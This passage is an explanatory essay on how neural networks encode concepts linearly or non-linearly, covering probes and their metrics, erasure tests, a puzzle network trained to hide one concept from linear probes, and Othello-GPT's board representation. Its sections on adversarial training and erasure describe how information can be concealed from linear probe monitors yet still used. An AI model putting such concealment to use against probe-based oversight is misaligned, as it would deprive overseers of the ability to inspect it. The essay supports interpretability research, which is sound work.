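# Linear and non-linear encoding in neural networks: what probes find and what erasure tests reveal

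## What a probe measures, and what linear and non-linear encoding mean

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results on. These results are called activations. The list of activations a layer computes for an input is that input's representation at that layer, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what each activation will stand for. A researcher who wants to know whether a network encodes a concept, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person in a biography, has to infer this from the activations.

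The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the representation. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records their representations at one layer, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The network stays frozen, so the probe can only use information already in the representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the version that uses only a weighted sum of the activations. They found that these probes separated the classes better at deeper layers, and attributed this to the network's last layer, which imposes linear separability on the layers before it.

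How a network stores a concept affects how easily people can read or remove it. If the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read it, and simple algebra can delete it. If the network stores the concept in some curved form, the same tools can fail to detect it even when a more flexible model reads it without error.

### Formulas and scores

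Write h for the representation and z for the concept, which is 0 or 1. The standard linear probe is logistic regression:

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The training procedure chooses the weights w and the offset b. A probe with one hidden layer first computes several weighted sums, cuts off their negative parts, and only then adds up:

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(v·r(Wh + c) + b), where r(t) = max(0, t)

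The cut-off r lets this probe respond to combinations and distances. Researchers commonly train either kind of probe by minimising cross-entropy, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) describes. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave the correct label, measured here in bits.

Any score needs a baseline. If nine examples in ten carry the same label, a probe that ignores its input and always predicts that label is right 90% of the time. This is the majority baseline. For log loss, the baseline is the lowest loss achievable by predicting a constant probability, which is 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one split and 1 bit for an even one. A probe should also beat controls with random labels or random networks, since a probe can learn a good deal by itself. The AUC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random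 positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so its baseline is 0.5 whatever the split.

### One bit, stored three ways

Suppose z is a fair coin flip and a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂. In a direction code, h₁ is +1 when z = 1 and −1 when z = 0, while h₂ varies at random. A linear probe with a large weight on h₁ and none on h₂ predicts z perfectly.

Now let h₁ and h₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the bit z be 1 when their product is positive, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 when it is negative, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR code (from "exclusive or"), and h₁ and h₂ together determine z completely. For the two points with z = 1, a linear probe computes the sums b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), which average to b. For the two points with z = 0, it computes b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), which also average to b. Log loss is a convex function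 of the sum (it curves upwards), so spreading two sums apart around b cannot lower their average loss. The best choice is therefore w = 0. With b = 0 as well, the probe predicts 50% every time, and its loss is exactly 1 bit per example, the same as for a probe without access to the representation.

A third code needs only one unit, which is 0 when z = 0 and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, when z = 1, so z is the unit's distance from 0. Both classes again have mean 0, so by the same argument the best logistic regression outputs a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *LEACE* that when all classes have equal means, no linear predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss.

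A linear rule can still get three quarters of the examples right. For the XOR code, guessing z = 1 whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1 is wrong only at (−1, −1). For the distance code, guessing z = 1 whenever the unit exceeds ½ is wrong only at −1, which accounts for a quarter of the examples. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy counts a confident error the same as a narrow one, while log loss penalizes the confident error more. A logistic probe that implements the XOR rule with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1 has 75% accuracy, but its log loss is about 1.44 bits per example, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting a probability of ½. About three quarters of the total loss comes from (−1, −1). The probe's AUC is 0.5, since one of the two positive points ranks above both negatives and the other ranks below both.

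AUC can also give a different result from log loss. If the distance code is changed so that a positive example sits at −2 a third of the time and at +1 otherwise, the class means are still equal, so the best logistic regression is still a constant. But the raw activation now ranks a random positive above a random negative two times in three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a linear score can be informative under AUC even when the class means are equal, although a logistic probe fitted to its optimum outputs a constant and so has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data it was fitted to.

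| Code | Lowest log loss, linear probe | Highest AUC, linear score | Highest accuracy, linear threshold | Lowest log loss, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0 bits | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| XOR | 1 bit | 0.5 | 75% | 0 bits |
| Distance from centre | 1 bit | 0.5 | 75% | 0 bits |
| Distance, lopsided | 1 bit | 0.67 | 83% | 0 bits |

The results in the last column require only two hidden units. On the XOR points, r(h₁ + h₂) + r(−h₁ − h₂) equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. For either distance code, r(h) + r(−h) equals the size of the activation. Applying a threshold and a large multiplier to these sums can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

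*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a different example of the disagreement between accuracy and log loss. A probe that always puts probability ½ + Δ on the correct label has perfect accuracy, but for small Δ its log loss is close to the 1 bit of a coin flip. With Δ = 0.01, it is 0.97 bits. The example seems weaker than the XOR one, because multiplying this probe's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, while no rescaling removes the disagreement in the XOR example. It matters when something keeps the weights small, such as a strong penalty on their size.

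So "the probe is at chance" is incomplete without naming the metric. The gap between accuracy and AUC can also arise by accident. On a finite sample, the class means of an XOR code almost never match exactly, so a fitted logistic regression has small, arbitrary weights instead of zeros. Choosing the threshold with the best accuracy can then give about 75%, even though the same probe's AUC is about 0.5.

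### Why mutual information does not settle it

Mutual information measures how much information about z the representation contains, without requiring a choice of probe. It is defined as I(Z; H) = H(Z) − H(Z | H), the uncertainty about the concept beforehand minus the uncertainty left for an ideal observer of the representation. Its value is 1 bit for every code in the table, so it doesn't distinguish a bit on a single axis from a bit encoded in a product.

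By the data-processing inequality, the output of any function, including a trained network, cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does. If the function can be reversed, no information is lost either, however badly the function scrambles the input. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word based on the whole sentence. They assumed that no two sentences ever receive identical vectors, which is a mild assumption for real-valued vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

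Estimating the mutual information still requires a probe. A probe's log loss is never lower than an ideal observer's uncertainty, so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. For each estimate they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In English, part-of-speech tags carried 3.61 bits of uncertainty, which the probe reduced to 0.23 on BERT's vectors and 0.39 on fastText's, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In Basque, BERT did worse than fastText, with 0.36 bits left compared with 0.29. In theory BERT's vectors can't carry less information than fastText's, since on the same assumption BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the Basque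 result to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set, and they end by urging the field to study ease of extraction instead.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a measure that does roughly this. Fix a family V of predictors, for example all logistic regressions, and require that the family can always ignore its input. The usable information, or V-information, is the lowest log loss that the family achieves without the representation, minus the lowest it achieves with it:

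I_V(H → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | H)

When V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it measures how much information the predictors in that family can extract. For the XOR code, the best constant guess has a loss of 1 bit and so does the best logistic regression on h₁ and h₂, so the usable information for linear predictors is 1 − 1 = 0. If the predictors can also use the product h₁h₂, the probability σ(a·h₁h₂) is on the correct side of 1/2 at all four points. Its loss log₂(1 + e^(−a)) goes to 0 as a grows, so the usable information in the same representation is now 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

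Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. An intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption makes the information usable, so computation can raise V-information even though it can never raise mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead holds that the inequality stands, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions agree on the facts, and both explain how a layer can "build up" a concept that was already in the input.

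A concept is linearly decodable at a layer if linear probes predict it better than a constant guess does. Its encoding is non-linear to the extent that a richer family of probes finds usable information that linear probes do not. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a highly non-linear code has high mutual information but low usable information.

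Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A very flexible probe might compute the concept for itself from raw material in the representation, and its success would then tell us little about what the network had done. Pimentel and colleagues reject this worry because, in their framework, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. Their view seems right if the question is how much information is present, such as how much a determined attacker could extract, but wrong if the question is what form the network has put the information into. A limited probe helps answer the question about form because it cannot compute the concept for itself.

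### The linear representation hypothesis

Much work on the internals of neural networks assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early motivation was the finding that word vectors obey rough arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Following Smith (2024), they distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

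One solid counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of the "some" concepts it covers. So Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset, together with a loss and a tolerance for it. The dataset matters because results on word arithmetic can vary widely between datasets. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, was reported to solve 75% of analogy questions on one test but solved less than 30% on a larger one.

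*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "represents as a direction". A concept is *stored* linearly if the representation is a sum h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, in which each concept zᵢ contributes its own fixed vector aᵢ. It can be *read* linearly if there is a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. Linear storage does not guarantee linear reading, though people often treat the two as equivalent. Suppose concept A adds 1 to a single unit and concept B adds 2, with at most one of them present at a time. Storage is linear by construction, and the unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Concept A is present only at the middle value, so if 0 and 2 are equally common, a linear probe for A can do no better than a constant guess. These are the three points of the distance code, moved up by one. Whether the arrangement counts as linear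 depends on which concepts are listed and which of the two meanings is intended.

Garg and colleagues also estimate how many units each kind of reading requires. Suppose that a layer must hold m concepts, of which at most k are active for any one input. If the concepts can be read by any method, a number of units proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. Linear reading needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) units, and k²·log m is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of units needed when any method is allowed, and comes close to quadrupling it when reading must be linear. In both cases, a layer can hold far more concepts than it has units.

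Neither claim implies that the network uses the concept. A probe shows that a label can be predicted from the representation, but later layers may not use the information that makes the prediction possible. Lee and colleagues treat whether the network uses the concept as a separate question that requires an intervention, which means editing the representation and checking whether the network's output changes accordingly.

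### The erasure test

The vector that stores a concept can differ from the vector that reads it, so removing the direction a probe reads may not remove the concept. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-unit representation and "happy" adds (1, 1), and either, both or neither can be present. The probe vector (1, −1) then reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). If we flatten the space along the probe's direction, "happy" still adds (1, 1), but "cat" now adds (½, ½). The old probe now always gives 0, but a new linear probe can pick up "cat" along the diagonal.

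For this reason researchers judge an erasure by a procedure with three steps:

1. Erase: change the representations, or train the network, so that the concept should no longer be predictable while other information survives.
2. Freeze: fix the result, so that nothing can adapt any further.
3. Attack: train fresh probes on the frozen representations, with labelled examples, and test them on held-out ones.

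The attacker must be newly trained because some methods erase a concept by training the network against one classifier, the adversary, and the network may learn to make that classifier fail while still encoding the concept. Erasure must also preserve the other information in the representations, since replacing them all with zeros would make any attacker fail but remove everything useful.

If an attack beats the baseline on held-out data, the representation still contains information about the concept. A failed attack doesn't show that the information is gone, because the attacker's log loss gives only a lower bound on what remains. When the attack fails, that bound is zero, and every representation contains at least zero information. The failure supports a claim only about the kind of attacker, the amount of data and the score that the researcher used. For example, a linear attacker fails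 on the XOR code, while a probe with two hidden units succeeds. A non-linear attacker may fail because it had too few examples or stopped training too early.

Some erasers guarantee equal class means on the data used to fit them. A linear probe trained on that same data therefore has an AUC of 0.5 by construction, and He and colleagues point out that this is no evidence about new data. Information that linear probes can't recover may also still be recoverable by other classifiers that look linear. Ravfogel and colleagues show that on XOR-like data, a classifier with four output classes can learn to predict which quadrant a point is in. Each boundary between its classes is a straight line, but the predicted class reveals the hidden bit.

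An attacker with unlimited computing power and data may be unable to recover information that one additional fact would reveal. If h₂ is erased from the XOR code, the remaining h₁ has no mutual information with the bit, so no probe can do better than chance. But anyone who learns h₂ from another source can recover the bit exactly by multiplying h₁ by h₂. He and colleagues study a practical version of this problem with chest radiographs, where the recipient of the erased representations may also know the diagnosis. After linear erasure, they could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

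## A classifier built to hide one feature from linear probes

In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), entrants examined a small network that stores one concept in much the same way as the distance code. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the network to predict eight yes/no concepts from a short text: whether it is a question, its sentiment, and whether it mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. At one layer, seven of the eight are represented linearly. Entrants had to identify the other one, explain how the layer represents it, and train their own model with an even stranger representation.

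A frozen sentence encoder, MiniLM, first converts the text to 384 numbers. Five more layers turn these into eight separate probabilities, and each prediction is right about 95% of the time or more. The layer in question has 64 units, and entrants recorded its activations after the ReLU (rectified linear unit), r(t) = max(0, t).

BlueDot lists more than 100 correct submissions, but the measurements below come from a few entrants' write-ups of their own work. All the measurements are of a single network, which BlueDot built to have an unusual representation. They are good evidence of how such a representation works and how to diagnose it, but no evidence of how often networks learn one.

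### From a failed linear probe to a curved boundary

One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the layer for each concept. For seven concepts, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the neural network had an AUC of 0.987 but the linear probe had 0.487, about the same as guessing, so the layer encodes country non-linearly.

The solver checked whether the "country" label was a simple combination of two other labels. If "country" happened to be true whenever exactly one of "food" and "person" was true, for example, a layer that stored those two as directions would contain "country" in XOR form without storing it separately. The solver compared the "country" labels with the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of the other seven labels, 63 combinations in all. About half the sentences mention a country, so an unrelated combination should match about half the time.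 The match rates ranged from 0.486 to 0.512. This rules out simple combinations of two labels, though the test could have missed a combination of three.

The solver then turned to the geometry. A plot of the activations along their directions of greatest spread showed the country sentences nearer the middle of the cloud and the others further out. Assigning each point to the class with the nearer mean gave an accuracy of only 0.495, from which the solver concluded that the country sentences have no single centre. That doesn't follow. If m₁ and m₀ are the two class means, the difference between the squared distances is

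|x − m₁|² − |x − m₀|² = 2(m₀ − m₁)·x + constant

The |x|² terms cancel, so the nearest-mean rule is itself linear. It would fail just as badly on a tight ball of country sentences inside a shell of other sentences, because the ball and the shell have the same mean.

Ranking sentences by the length of their activation vectors did better. Country sentences have shorter vectors, so the AUC was 0.21, or 0.79 with the ranking inverted. But length is a crude measure of distance from the middle of the data, because it also reflects all the variation due to the other seven concepts and is measured from the point where every activation is zero. No activation is negative after a ReLU, so that point is at a corner of the space rather than in the middle of the data.

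The next step was a quadratic probe, which can learn for itself which directions matter and where the centre is. The solver reduced the 64 activations to their eight principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most), added all the squares and products of these eight numbers, and trained a logistic regression on the result. Its score for a point x is

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

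where the symmetric matrix A holds the weights on the squares and products. This probe had an AUC of 0.973. With only two components the AUC was 0.86, and with about twelve it levelled off at 0.99.

A quadratic probe has an advantage over a small neural network, which is that its weights describe a shape. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … (its eigenvectors) along which the products disappear and only squares remain:

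xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If they all have the same sign, the boundary between the classes is a closed surface such as an ellipsoid. If the signs are mixed, it is saddle-like. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the others, the quadratic term varies almost entirely along one axis. The distance code from the previous section needs only h², which has a single eigenvalue. The XOR code needs h₁h₂, which equals ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)² and so has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

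For "country" the eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.927, −0.831, −0.519, −0.463, −0.073 and 0.704. The first is more than three times as large in magnitude as the second, and it is negative, so the score for "country" falls as a point moves away from the centre along q₁ in either direction. This is a distance code with the labels reversed, since the concept is present near the centre. The size of an eigenvalue also depends on how widely the data spread along its axis, so a better test of q₁'s contribution is to use it alone. That gave an AUC of 0.944, compared with about 0.97 for all eight axes.

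### One axis or a plane

The solver then compared q₁ with the directions that linear probes had found for the other seven concepts. q₁ had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the "food" direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and at most 0.39 in absolute value with any other. The squared position along the "food" direction predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than q₁ did.

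On this reading, one axis carries two concepts. As an illustration, let t be the position along it and put the four kinds of sentence at these points:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | t = +2 | t = +1 |
| No food | t = −2 | t = −1 |

The sign of t gives "food" and its magnitude gives "country". The two labels are nearly independent in the data, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between them. A country appears in 381 of the 749 sentences without food and in 365 of the 751 with it.

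As with the distance code, a linear threshold could be right about 75% of the time here, but the best logistic regression gives every input the same probability. Two other entrants who trained linear probes on this layer reported held-out accuracies of 43% and about 44.5%. Scores below 50% suggest that the weak pattern these probes fitted in the training sentences was reversed in the test sentences.

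*Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* describes "country" as a pure XOR with "food", which is another way of stating the single-axis reading. Its test projected each point onto an axis that separates "country" among sentences with the same "food" label, then multiplied the result by +1 or −1 according to "food". This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. The multiplication corresponds to multiplying t in the table above by its sign, which gives its magnitude. The description is also consistent with the failed search for an XOR among the labels, because knowing whether a sentence mentions food tells you which way "country" moves the activations, not whether the sentence mentions a country.

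The second-place solver found that two dimensions, a plane, were enough to predict "country". The solver trained neural probes to predict it from only k weighted sums of the 64 activations. Accuracy was 0.947 with one sum and 0.973 with two, compared with 0.967 for a probe on all 64 activations. Training could stretch and skew the probe's two axes, which met at 61°, so the solver converted them to perpendicular axes of equal scale before interpreting distances.

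In the corrected plane, the country sentences form four small clusters around the centre and the other sentences lie further out. A sentence's direction from the centre encodes its combination of "food" and "sentiment". A probe that used only this direction predicted "food" with an accuracy of 0.983 and "sentiment" with 0.980, but "country" with only 0.463.

The two solvers used different scores, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but their write-ups agree on much of the structure. Both put "country" near the centre, with "food" on opposite sides of it. The single-axis solver saw a segment with points on either side, which is how a disc surrounded by a ring looks edge-on. The second-place solver's own results show that this view captures most of the code, since one dimension gives an accuracy of 0.947. Adding a second dimension roughly halves the error rate, from 5.3% to 2.7%.

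The quadratic probe also gives some evidence of a plane. Its second eigenvalue, −2.58, has the same sign as the first, so its score also falls with distance along a second axis, but more slowly. The dominant axis also has a cosine of 0.33 with "sentiment". The single-axis solver's claim that all the information about "country" lies on the "food" axis is therefore too strong. A plane with one dominant direction fits both sets of results better, although neither solver checked whether the quadratic probe's two strongest axes span the plane that the other solver found.

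### Whether the network uses the distance

The probe results show only that a probe can predict "country" from a point's distance to the centre. The second-place solver also tested the network itself by moving points around the plane, holding the other 62 dimensions fixed, and running the rest of the original network on the edited activations. The network's own output, with no probe involved, was "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it.

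The solver then changed each sentence's distance from the centre without changing its direction. Moving sentences without a country inward flipped the network's "country" prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving country sentences outward flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. This is strong evidence that distance from the centre in this plane controls the "country" output and very little else.

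The solver flattened the plane to see what the network could do without it. It gave every test sentence the same average position in the plane and left the other 62 dimensions alone. Accuracy on "country" fell to 0.501, which is what a constant prediction would score, while accuracy on the other concepts fell by at most about two percentage points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of "country" remains outside the plane, but the result shows only that the network's existing later layers can't use one. The erasure test would require training a new non-linear probe on the remaining 62 dimensions.

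In the same experiment, flattening the plane barely hurt the network's own "food" predictions, even though "food" can be predicted from the plane with an accuracy of 0.983. The later layers must also be able to get "food" from elsewhere in the layer. This complicates the idea of a shared axis, because "country" shares its axis with a copy of "food" that the network doesn't depend on.

A probe might also find a plane that predicts the concept well but differs from the one the network uses. To check this, the solver computed the gradient of the network's "country" output with respect to the 64 activations for each sentence. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations alters the output fastest, and computing it requires neither a probe nor labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they span overlapped the best probe's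 plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Some weaker probes scored only about 0.33. So the best probe's plane was a good but inexact approximation of the network's, and training another probe from a different random start could give a noticeably worse approximation.

*Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* uses distributed alignment search to find a single coordinate that carries a concept's causal effect. Copying that coordinate's value from one sentence's activations into another's flipped the network's output. This supports the view that one direction dominates, though the summary gives no flip rate to compare with the results for the plane.

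### How a ReLU deletes a linear copy and the next layer rebuilds it

Linear probes can read "country" in the layers just before and after the puzzle layer. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* gives probe accuracies of 0.99 before the puzzle layer, 0.43 at it and 0.96 after it. The second-place solver traced the drop to the ReLU.

Just before the ReLU, a linear probe can still detect "country" well. Almost all of this linear signal is in 53 of the 64 units, whose values are negative for nearly every sentence. A linear probe on these 53 units had an accuracy of 0.981, and one on the other 11 had 0.476. For example, if one of the 53 is at −1 for country sentences and −3 for the rest, a linear probe separates the two easily, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. This happens to nearly all 53 units, so the linear copy of "country" is lost. Only about eleven units still vary much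 after the ReLU, which may be why the quadratic probe stopped improving at about twelve components.

The distance code is already present before the ReLU. Classifying sentences by their distance from the centre of the plane had an accuracy of 0.931 before the ReLU and 0.948 after it. The values entering the ReLU are weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, and weighted sums can rotate or stretch an arrangement of points but can't produce a new non-linear one. The previous layer must therefore already contain two copies of "country", one linear and one based on distance, and the ReLU deletes only the linear one.

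The next layer turns distance back into a direction by a two-dimensional version of the identity r(h) + r(−h) = |h|. Each of its 16 most important units for "country" responds to one side of a line across the plane. The unit is at zero on one side and grows as a point moves further across to the other. The lines face outward in different directions around the centre, so a point far out activates some of these units whichever way it lies, while a point near the centre activates them little. In an idealised version with K evenly spaced directions u₁, …, u_K and every line passing through the centre, the sum is

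r(u₁·x) + … + r(u_K·x) ≈ (K/π)·|x|

The sum grows in proportion to the distance |x|, so a linear probe on the new layer only needs to add up these units and apply a threshold. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the new layer makes the information usable by linear probes again. In the real network, the directions are unevenly spaced, so the boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle.

The single-axis solver thinks the network put two concepts on one axis because it had run out of free directions. That seems unlikely, since the layer has 64 units for eight concepts and 53 of those units are almost always at zero. The second-place solver suspects instead that BlueDot trained the network against an adversary to make "country" hard for linear probes to read at exactly this layer.

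The entrants' own models show that such training can work. The single-axis solver trained a network against a linear adversary, after which a linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.519 and a non-linear one had 0.974. In the second-place solver's replacement model, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.636 and a quadratic probe about 0.99. But hiding a concept from linear probes across a whole layer is not automatic. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* encoded "sentiment" as a ring in two dimensions of the shared layer, and a linear probe on the full layer still scored 0.93.

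## The Othello board: non-linear under one labelling, linear under another

Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in a board game, at first seemed to have developed a non-linear representation without being designed to, unlike BlueDot's network, which was deliberately given an unusual one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that two-layer probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. In 2023 other researchers probed for a slightly different set of labels, and linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

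In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so working out the board from the list of moves requires non-trivial computation.

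Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per representation. It takes the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. The squares are given as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4, or that there are colours or a board at all. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

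### Probing for black and white

For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. They also probed a network with random weights, to see how much the probes could achieve without any training of the network. These are the error rates in percent after each layer:

| Layer | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, random network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
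|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Training the network improved the linear probes by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The two-layer probes improved far more, and their error rate fell to 1.7% after layer 7. The random network also preserves some record of the moves, but the two-layer probes did hardly better on it than the linear ones, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from the moves. The pattern was weaker in a network trained on about 112,000 championship games, where error rates were about 24% for linear probes and 9.4% at best for two-layer probes.

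Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They chose a square and edited the representation x until the two-layer probe reported a different state for it, by repeating the step

x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss for the desired board and α is the step size. Later layers partly restored the original board from activations that the edit hadn't touched, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. Then they compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it missed. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

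This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the information the probe decodes. But it doesn't show whether that information is encoded linearly, because gradient descent through a two-layer probe changes whatever features the probe combines, and those features could be linear.

### Probing for mine and yours

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, came across the alternative labelling while looking at individual units. One unit in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. Both cases fit the same pattern if one labels the discs by owner, with D1 belonging to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

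*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) compared the two labellings layer by layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty were about 75% accurate at every layer. Probes for mine, yours and empty were 90.8% accurate after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth on. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported almost the same numbers for the original network, with a peak of 99.6%. The 90.9% it lists for the representation before the first layer is probably shifted by one layer, since the probe there could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time.

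Simple algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let s be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc belongs to the player to move when the two agree, so ownership is

m = c·s

Since s² = 1, multiplying both sides by s gives

c = m·s

If the layer stores ownership and turn along two separate directions, colour is their product, which is the XOR code. A disc that stays black all game is alternately "mine" and "yours", so its contribution to the representation reverses with every move. Black and white discs therefore make the same average contribution over odd and even moves, and a linear probe cannot separate them.

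This also roughly predicts how badly linear probes should do. Emptiness doesn't depend on the turn, so a linear probe can still identify empty squares and has to guess the colour of the rest. If a fraction e of squares are empty, its accuracy should be

e + (1 − e)/2

With e = 0.53, as in Li and colleagues' data, that is 76.5%. Their linear probes scored slightly higher, between 76.9% and 79.6%. This may be because the player who has just moved has just gained discs, and so has slightly more than half of them on average. Knowing whose turn it is therefore gives a weak hint about every disc's colour.

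The algebra also implies that colour should become linear if the probe sees only positions with the same player to move, because s is then constant. Nanda tested this by training linear probes on only odd or only even moves. They were nearly perfect, and they transferred reasonably well to the other moves once Nanda reversed their output. Nanda suspects that the two-layer probes had learned to compute the XOR of ownership and turn. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear code underneath, whereas Wattenberg, who also worked on the 2022 study, had expected a genuinely non-linear one.

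The relative labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer, whereas the original method used gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the original method. Emptying a square cut it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11. They also found that the network linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Some of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. This is further evidence that the network computes the board in relative terms.

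The network doesn't seem to rely on this linear code equally at every layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had almost no effect, although linear probes were about as accurate there as at any other layer. Single-layer networks also encoded the relative board linearly, but editing that encoding did not steer their predictions. In the full network, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, so predicting those moves may not require the whole board.

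### Can every non-linear code be relabelled?

Whether a concept is "non-linearly encoded" depends on the label the researcher chose. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

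Any non-linear code can be trivially relabelled. A researcher can pick any direction in activation space and define a new concept as "being on the positive side of it", which is linear by construction. For the relabelling to explain anything, the new label should at least have a definition that doesn't mention the activations. "This disc belongs to the player to move" meets this condition. It also matters whether the new label describes the information that the rest of the network uses.

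BlueDot's puzzle network passes the first test but not the second. Take the simplified picture in which one axis carries both "food" and "country", and write f and k for the two labels as +1 or −1. The four positions in that picture are then

t = 1.5f − 0.5fk

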